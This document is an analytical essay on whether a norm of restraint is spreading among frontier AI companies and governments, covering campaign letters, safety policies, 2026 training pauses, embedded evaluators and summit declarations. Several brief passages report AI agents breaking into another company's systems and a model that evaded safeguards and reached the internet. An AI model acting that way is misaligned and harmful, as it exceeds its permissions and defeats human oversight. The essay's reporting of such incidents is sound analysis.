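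Alliances of asset managers and insurers also failed under similar pressure, and banks copying other banks could not have caused either collapse. BlackRock left the asset managers' group in January 2025, and the group suspended its activities shortly afterwards. It later dropped its requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). The insurers' alliance lost many of its members in 2023, before Trump's re-election, after antitrust threats from state officials.

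A single shock explains the last departures less well. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left between eight and nine months after the election. Barclays said that most of the global banks had gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's transition. A bank that had reached its threshold would give this reason, but it is also a more comfortable one to give than fear of American politicians.

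Most likely the shock drove out the American banks, and their absence then made membership less valuable to the others. The available evidence isn't enough to determine how much each process contributed. A better test would be whether, among banks with similar operations in the United States, those whose closest competitors had already left were quicker to leave.

Counting members would have given little warning in either case. The alliance was close to its peak size in the autumn of 2024, and well over a hundred banks still belonged when it suspended its work. A minority of members had left by then, including many of the largest. According to theories of norm decay, norms weaken when violations go unpunished, but these banks also faced threats from American officials if they stayed.

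### Pledges, rules and penalties

The Montreal Protocol put countries outside it at a disadvantage. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had no penalties for outsiders, while its members were exposed to penalties from others. A voluntary pledge can survive while members lose little by keeping it. Once the American banks stood to lose a lot by keeping theirs, nothing in the alliance's rules gave them a reason to stay.

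A treaty also solves the antitrust problem. If America's five CFC producers had privately agreed to halve their output, they would have formed a cartel. Because governments required the same cut, the companies could comply without any agreement among themselves. The concern behind antitrust law, that producers can profit by restricting supply, was still justified. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*, the EPA estimated that scarcity could bring producers $7.2 billion in extra profits. Congress later taxed some of the windfall. Producers cooperated directly on testing the toxicity of substitutes but competed fiercely to sell them.

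A legally binding commitment may achieve little without a penalty for breaking it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of Canada, which accepted a binding limit on its emissions when it ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In 2005 its emissions were 30% above that limit, and its government had given up on meeting it.

The two cases differ in more than their rules, which limits what the comparison can prove. CFC producers had substitutes to sell, while a bank that refused an oil company lost a customer to another bank. The American government also pushed hard for the ozone treaty, whereas many American politicians attacked the alliance. A binding agreement on bank lending would have needed support from some of those politicians.

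Penalties work only if outsiders believe members will impose them. Members of the Montreal Protocol lost little by refusing to trade in a few chemicals with outsiders, and the refusal protected their own industries. Barrett warns that trade restrictions powerful enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. Members of such a treaty would have to restrict much more of their trade, possibly with countries whose goods they could not easily replace.

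## Campaigners, laboratory staff and AI company pledges

No treaty yet penalises AI companies for racing the way the Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed outside it, so people who want restraint have had to rely on persuasion and on promises that companies can rewrite. Since 2023 they have won over many of the laboratories' leaders, although the statement those leaders signed asks for much less than the first campaigners did.

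### From a six-month pause to a global slowdown

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the first widely noticed appeal for restraint in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a letter, the institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also argued more broadly that laboratories should develop powerful systems only when "we are confident that their effects will be positive", according to a copy of the letter on Longterm Wiki. Over 30,000 people signed, by Longterm Wiki's count. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

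No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He also said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Promising to wait six months might therefore have changed OpenAI's plans little, but he didn't do so. The letter clearly stated who had to do what and for how long, which Finnemore and Sikkink would count in its favour. But no company had accepted that standard, and Altman disputed its terms and didn't apologise for ignoring it.

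The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, set a condition instead of a time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has strong public support. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported that AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders had signed, and that the institute's own polling found general public agreement. No chief executive of a leading laboratory signed. Unlike a six-month pause, which would have ended by itself, this ban could last as long as scientists disagreed about safety. A company that accepted it might have to abandon its main goal.

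No government imposed the ban, and campaigners included it in their next appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. The declaration also demands off switches, independent oversight, honest descriptions of what AI systems can do, and a prohibition on systems that improve themselves autonomously. The organisations that endorsed it rarely campaign together. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America, but also the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

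A coalition this broad could keep restraint from becoming associated with one party. In the experiment run around the 2020 US elections, that kind of association made norms much harder to tip. The coalition's breadth also makes support harder to interpret. A teachers' union might endorse the declaration mainly to protect children or jobs, and its endorsement doesn't show how hard it would fight for a ban on superintelligence. The prohibition on autonomous self-improvement did little to slow the laboratories. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed that its model was writing most of the company's code.

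Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a teaching document, so it has no signatories. In October he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles were already known but that the world lacked institutions to put them into practice, Catholic World News reported. The pope has the kind of moral standing that can make a state "critical" in norm-cascade theory. His support can make restraint more respectable, but because he builds no AI, it does not itself make restraint more common among those racing to develop it.

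The newest campaign recruits through YouTube. In Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, creators ask the public to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". They want governments to track AI chips, agree on a speed limit and create a watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

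The creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, but many subscribers must follow more than one creator, and they have not signed anything themselves. The creators also gave different reasons. One cited the AI agents that had hacked a company, another cited misinformation, and a third cited the environment and the decline of critical thinking. The plan on the same site goes further than the pledge by backing the call for no smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe, so a politician could assume that someone who signed for a slowdown supports a ban.

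### What laboratory staff signed

The laboratory staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had much more power over the technology. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei; Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Any of them could help slow work on a frontier model without waiting for a government.

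They did not promise to do so, and asked Washington only for help building the tools for pacing, because society "may need the option to buy time". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and concluded that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party verifying that every company was slowing down at the same time. The 1,386 signatures are therefore strong evidence of support for building those tools, but weak evidence of support for using them.

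SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day the statement was published. About 82% of the eventual signatories had therefore signed before the public saw it. If the published list had set off a cascade, most people would have signed after seeing their colleagues' names. Staff may have influenced one another while the organisers were recruiting, but the public count can't show whether they did.

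The launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories was also uneven.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google employs far more people than Anthropic but supplied about a third as many signatories. About a quarter of the 1,134 signatories (267) signed anonymously. If they did so to hide their support from colleagues or employers, and not just out of a general preference for privacy, others probably agreed but did not sign, as Kuran's account of hidden preferences would predict.

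Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials, according to Axios, so the statement was not a revolt by staff against management. The approval of at least one critical actor makes the request more likely to succeed, but it also means that a company with a great deal to lose helped decide how much to request. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman was still saying in September that pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

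### Why a public list can matter

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

Suppose two companies are in an assurance game, so each would slow down if it were confident that the other would too. It isn't enough for the head of company A to learn privately that the head of company B is worried. If B doesn't know that A has found out, B may expect A to keep racing, and so keep racing itself. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to slow down either. The two heads could talk privately, but each would still wonder whether the other would stand by what they said. When both sign a public list, each sees the other's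 name and knows that the other has seen theirs.

A public list works much like the poll in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, but the signal is much weaker. The students learned that others wanted to switch, while employees who read the statement learned only that others see a possible need for coordination.

The list also made a less helpful belief public. The signatories endorsed its warning about competitive pressure, and Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That would give little encouragement to a company that had considered going first. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge is not enough, and somebody would have to change the payoffs. This may be why the signatories addressed the government rather than their own employers, and why Sutskever commented that the effort "works only if it is done internationally".

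Schulman also hoped that laboratories would start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved, and there are signs that they have. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, but predicts that he will find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree.

### Promises and their exceptions

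Companies had already promised restraint in writing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a plan for staying below them. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold.

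On paper, the companies' commitments were a much stronger restraint norm than anything in the 2026 staff statement. Most of the critical actors had endorsed them, and about a dozen companies had published plans by 2025. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has crossed one, and nobody can punish a breach. The commitments therefore did more to establish that a responsible company has a safety policy than to settle what the policy must forbid.

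The companies soon added exceptions for competition to their policies. Anthropic's October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

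These conditions are stricter than a simple promise to match the competition, and they have some logic, because a safeguard protects the public less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the least careful developer would still have some influence over everyone's standards. In Granovetter's terms, one company that abandons its safeguards could be the instigator whose example leads the next to do the same.

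Anthropic went further in 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

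Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, without the commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap for Anthropic, public reports on risk and a procedure for outside review. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic kept this structure in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July. A standard that its owner revises this often is hard for outsiders to enforce, even if each revision is an improvement.

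Anthropic acknowledged the change. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes its argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Anthropic was making an excuse while accepting the norm, because it still thought that dangerous development should stop but said that it could not be the only one to stop.

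The person who led the rewriting defended it differently in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year and thought that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He conceded that the old policy had given people the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". His defence is a more serious challenge to the norm, since it implies that a fixed promise to pause was a poor way to reduce risk even before competition grew.

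Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some no longer considered any laboratory's safety commitments worth having and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Their criticism punished Anthropic, but apparently only mildly, since nine months later the company went public in what *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) calls a "blockbuster IPO".

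OpenAI's newest proposal leaves its limits open, so it gives the company no fixed limit to break. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

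That is a little harsh, because a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer could be strict if someone independent judged the proof. But a limit defined relative to people rises as people learn to do more with AI, and without a number nobody can yet say what would exceed it. Anthropic has promised more detail in a policy on the pace of development, which it plans to publish by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

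### Models that companies held back

Companies' sacrifices matter more than their written promises, and in 2026 they made some by delaying models. Governments forced some of these delays. In early summer, for example, Anthropic suspended access to two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Because the companies were obeying officials, those cases are little evidence of a norm. The table lists delays that the companies presented as their own decisions, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) and Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

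| Month in 2026 | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | A break-in by its own AI agents, and the hacking ability of its Astra model |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model had evaded safeguards and reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Security and alignment below the standard it wanted |
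| Announced in November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Inadequate filters against misuse |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Unfinished testing and monitoring |

The August pause is the best example of a company acting as its written policy required. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, which also contains the 2025 exception for rivals. The company had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work and delayed Astra's wider release. However, the break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, had already frightened Altman and embarrassed OpenAI, so he might have paused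 without any policy.

The pause cost something. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI says that it "incurred great cost" in strengthening its safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the extra computing is about 20% of whatever the new monitoring covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. This expense is better evidence of restraint than the two-week pause, because it continues for as long as the monitoring does, whereas a company can make up for a short pause by working faster afterwards.

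There were also reasons to doubt OpenAI's pause. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI holds off frontier training for two weeks"), noted that Altman still expected to release new models soon, and that the delay would affect only more distant ones. Some commenters suspected that laboratories would start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. On the other hand, a company that is behind has more to lose from a pause than a comfortable leader. OpenAI's quarterly revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and OpenAI's investors were impatient. A version of Astra was publicly available by December.

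Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, but in November it began a six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up about half its lead. Amodei insisted that no incident had prompted the decision, and said that the company might extend the pause in January.

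One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be reckless, because an insider would expose it. Amodei's other announced changes are harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. He had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

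Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company much harm. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly as there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If investors did approve of the delay, it looks less like a sacrifice and is a poorer test of Anthropic's commitment. But other companies may learn that restraint costs less than they had feared, and a lower c in the formula bx − c brings the tipping point closer.

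These delays meet the test of a costly change in behaviour by critical actors more clearly than anything before them. An earlier delay may have cost Anthropic even more. It had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. That restraint did not spread. The 2026 delays did not amount to pacing either, because each company was mostly responding to its own models. Anthropic saw no need to slow down when OpenAI paused in August, and OpenAI had its own reasons for caution by the time Anthropic stopped in November.

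### Resignations

Some employees thought this was far too little. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

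Someone who resigns gives up a job, so a resignation is good evidence of what that person believes, but it doesn't show what the company will do. OpenAI's reply is more useful evidence of a norm, since a company that felt free to race would not need to explain that it sometimes slows down.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio asked others to follow, in a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Skilled people who leave over safety could put pressure on the companies they leave, much as Amodei says recruits do on the companies they turn down. He says he asks each new employee who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

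It depends on candidates meaning what they say. Mowshowitz points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices to fit in. The rival company would then misjudge how much talented people care about safety.

Granovetter's model suggests that Bengio's advice carries a greater danger. If a laboratory's staff differ in how many colleagues must object before they object too, those who would speak up first are also the most likely to resign. Once they leave, the remaining staff might include many who would have joined a protest against a dangerous training run, but none who would start one. Resignations could therefore make a laboratory less able to restrain itself, while also making outsiders more determined to restrain it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many people leave and how much publicity they get, and two departures, however prominent,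 are too few to tell.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly when a company chose to let them test it, often shortly before release. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. According to its *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Johnson reports that SecureBio and Accenture also have people inside the company.

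About a month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to act as embedded assessors. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Of the practices discussed here, this one comes closest to spreading among critical actors as the theory describes. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily, and OpenAI, its main competitor, followed within weeks. But only two companies have adopted it, and it requires fairly little of them. A White House accord had also encouraged the practice in September, so OpenAI might have been responding to the government rather than to Anthropic.

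A company in an assurance game needs to know whether its rivals are really restrained, and at present it has only their announcements. Evaluators with enough access could confirm whether Anthropic had a model ready to train in November, or whether OpenAI's largest run had stayed on hold. METR works inside both companies, which puts it in an unusually good position to compare them. But it could help them trust each other only if both let it publish such facts, which are among the most commercially sensitive they have.

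### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a careful company does more good by building advanced AI than by refusing to. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. By working at the frontier, he says, Anthropic can develop safety techniques that others copy, attract people who care about responsible practices, and tell the public what the newest systems can do. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, though it also works to some extent from behind. Stopping, he argues, would leave the choices to others, including authoritarian states. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop".

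Pachocki makes a different argument for OpenAI. He sees defence as the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, since people will need powerful and reliable AI to secure infrastructure and to protect against rogue agents. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he also warns that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness". But defence and recklessness are hard to separate under his own argument. As each company's AI advances, it becomes more dangerous to lack a defence against it, so the need for defence can keep a race going by itself.

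There is evidence for the Race to the Top. Anthropic published the first policy of its kind in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and sixteen companies promised at Seoul to write one. GovAI notes that these policies became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, which is how norms are supposed to become rules. California now requires developers to publish transparency reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project used this rule to accuse Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, of possibly breaking the law when it released Grok 4.5 without one. But the promise to pause, which Anthropic itself gave up, was the part of these policies that could have slowed the race, and it spread much less than the habit of writing and publishing a policy.

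Whether Anthropic should stay in the race also depends on what would happen without it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley illustrated this by supposing that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and about 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance overall and leaving gives 60%, so on these numbers Anthropic should stay.

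The calculation assumes that the others would behave the same way without Anthropic. If instead they hurry because Anthropic is close behind or ahead of them, and without it would take enough care to raise their own chance to 75%, then Anthropic should leave. Amodei thinks that the company's good influence outweighs any speeding up of the field. Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is a bad one because the standards Anthropic is pulling others towards are still "woefully inadequate". Nobody has measured the number they disagree about, and both would probably accept that a slowdown by everyone would be better than Anthropic either staying or leaving.

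Any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use the same reasoning. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the technology. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 to put more weight on safety. Musk launched xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of these founders gave safety as a reason, and each new company added a competitor to the race.

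## Government statements and talks on frontier AI

Many leaders of the top AI laboratories have turned to governments for help because each company doubts that its rivals would slow down too. Governments have discussed frontier AI at summits since 2023, and many now agree on testing models and sharing information about risks. None of their main joint statements includes a call to develop AI more slowly.

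### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The table gives the number of signatories when each text first appeared. One of the seven, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, came from individuals and private organisations, not governments.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | What the signatories ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Joint study of the risks, more openness and testing by developers |
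| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies | Refused | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations | – | – | International limits on AI by the end of 2026 |
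| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Signed | Signed | Voluntary cooperation and wider access |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign | Mandatory testing, incident reporting, a possible international institution |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil-society organisations | Did not sign | Did not sign | Common methods of evaluation and published results |

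The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. Every country that attended accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the dangers together and encouraged developers to be open about how they measured them. The statement was easy to sign because it didn't require governments to pass laws or companies to stop anything.

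Ministers went further in Seoul six months later, agreeing to work out at what point a model's abilities would pose severe risks without proper safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. Every government could have used a shared threshold to decide when to demand that a company stop.

The French hosts of the Paris summit wanted to attract investment and spread the benefits of AI, and the final statement was largely about access, work and sustainability. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, saying that the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The two refusals look the same in a count of signatures, though the American government was wary of regulation and the British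 government wanted more about security.

Supporters of AI Red Lines, including Nobel laureates and employees of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do and to enforce the agreement. They proposed, for example, that AI must never control nuclear weapons or copy itself without human approval. They called for an agreement by the end of 2026, but governments had not reached one by early December.

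In New Delhi the United States and China again both signed the summit's declaration. All of its commitments were voluntary, so Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, could support it while telling the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

### The Call for Control

In the summer of 2026, AI systems escaped from tests and broke into real companies' computers, which led heads of government to take up the issue of loss of control. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries joined the president of the European Commission in an appeal that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

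They want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

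The signatories cite a warning by scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. But none of the signatories' three requests would slow development, since a company that tests before release can still train models as fast as it likes. The proposed institution could verify compliance and would give governments an occasion to meet, so it might eventually help them organise a slowdown. These governments have clearly endorsed only the mildest of the four restraint norms, testing before release.

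Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded to the Call a week later by urging people to press AI companies for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

Published counts of the signatories differ. The opening list has 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 24 September the count was 22 countries, according to *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The list was open, so more countries may have joined, but someone may also have mistaken the 22 people on the first list for 22 countries.

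Stanciuc also lists the major AI powers that had not signed by 22 September: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

### Counting to one-third

Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms rarely tip before about a third of states have adopted them, which would be about 65 of the United Nations' 193 members. The Call for Control opened with 20, or roughly 10%. The president of the Commission can't commit the EU's members by signing, but even if she could, the 19 members not already counted would bring the total only to 39.

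The norm looks much more successful when judged by support for a less demanding text. The New Delhi Declaration had 88 signatories by the end of February 2026, nearly all of them countries, so well over a third of states had endorsed it. If such endorsements could tip a norm of restraint, governments should have been rushing to adopt limits by the summer. But the declaration was closer to a principle than a norm, and a government can support a principle without changing any policy.

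Counts also depend on how each text gathered its signatures. The 28 countries at Bletchley were Britain and the countries it had invited, so the count reflects the size of the guest list as much as the popularity of the idea. The Call for Control came from a group of like-minded leaders who then invited others to join. Almost every summit has produced a new text with different requests, so nobody can plot an adoption curve from these numbers. The 20 signatories in September agreed to something stricter than the 88 in February did, so the smaller number does not mean that support fell.

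The better measure for a forecaster would be a repeated count of the governments that support one specific rule. "No company releases a frontier model without independent testing" is specific enough, and the Call's signatories have more or less endorsed it. If the number of signatories grew from 20 to 65 within a year or two, and the later ones signed without much pressure at home, that would resemble the cascade in women's suffrage.

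It could still leave the race much as it is. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, so the Call's governments had very little frontier development within their borders. They do control large markets, and if a group that included Germany, Canada and Australia refused to let companies sell untested models there, a company might decide to test every model. But those governments cannot stop a laboratory in California from training a model or using it for research.

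### A week at the United Nations

The Call appeared as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. On the same day, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre reports that on Tuesday, in his farewell address to the leaders, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. French and Finnish leaders pressed for stronger controls.

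Two months after laboratory staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was using the same term. This is modest evidence that the idea was spreading beyond the people who build AI. It is weaker evidence that people agree on what the term means, since Amodei and the AI Futures Project already disagree about that. Guterres can make a norm more respectable, but he has no power over any developer, and his successor takes office in January.

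In his own speech, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His administration opposes limits that an international body could impose on Americans, but it does accept others. It set up the voluntary vetting of models in June, and a week after the speech it signed the accord with six companies.

On Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue briefed the UN Security Council. Delangue runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. All three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests are close to those in the Call for Control, and milder than the slowdown that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed eleven days earlier.

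The executives were also asking for help from a body in which the United States can veto any resolution, a day after the US president had ruled out international governance. Two of the most important American companies therefore supported more international cooperation on safety than their own government would accept. The companies may want rules, or they may have felt safe asking for rules that seemed unlikely to be adopted.

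Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's speeches but wanted laws. He called on every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm their systems cause, and to halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A government could do this without American agreement, though its citizens and businesses would lose products they use.

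### The Paris Call

Companies and governments signed a joint text on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the government signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio represented.

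Five of the six governments on the Paris list had already signed the Call for Control, so France was the only addition. The two opening lists together cover 21 countries. Germany, Spain, Singapore and a dozen other supporters of the Call were not on the Paris list, and neither were the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. Major companies missing from the list included Google, Meta, Amazon, Musk's SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer. The organisers left the declaration open and said they were updating it, so these absences are as of its first day.

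The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control and misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and stress-test results.

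These measures could be useful because each company currently chooses its own tests, so a rival cannot easily tell whether a reassuring result reflects a safe model or an easy test. Comparable results would help companies in an assurance game judge how cautious their rivals are, but not how fast those rivals are training their next models.

The companies also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the authority. The US federal framework for vetting models is voluntary, so for Anthropic and OpenAI the commitment added little to what federal policy already expected. If Congress passed binding standards, the companies would have to follow them regardless of what they had signed in Paris.

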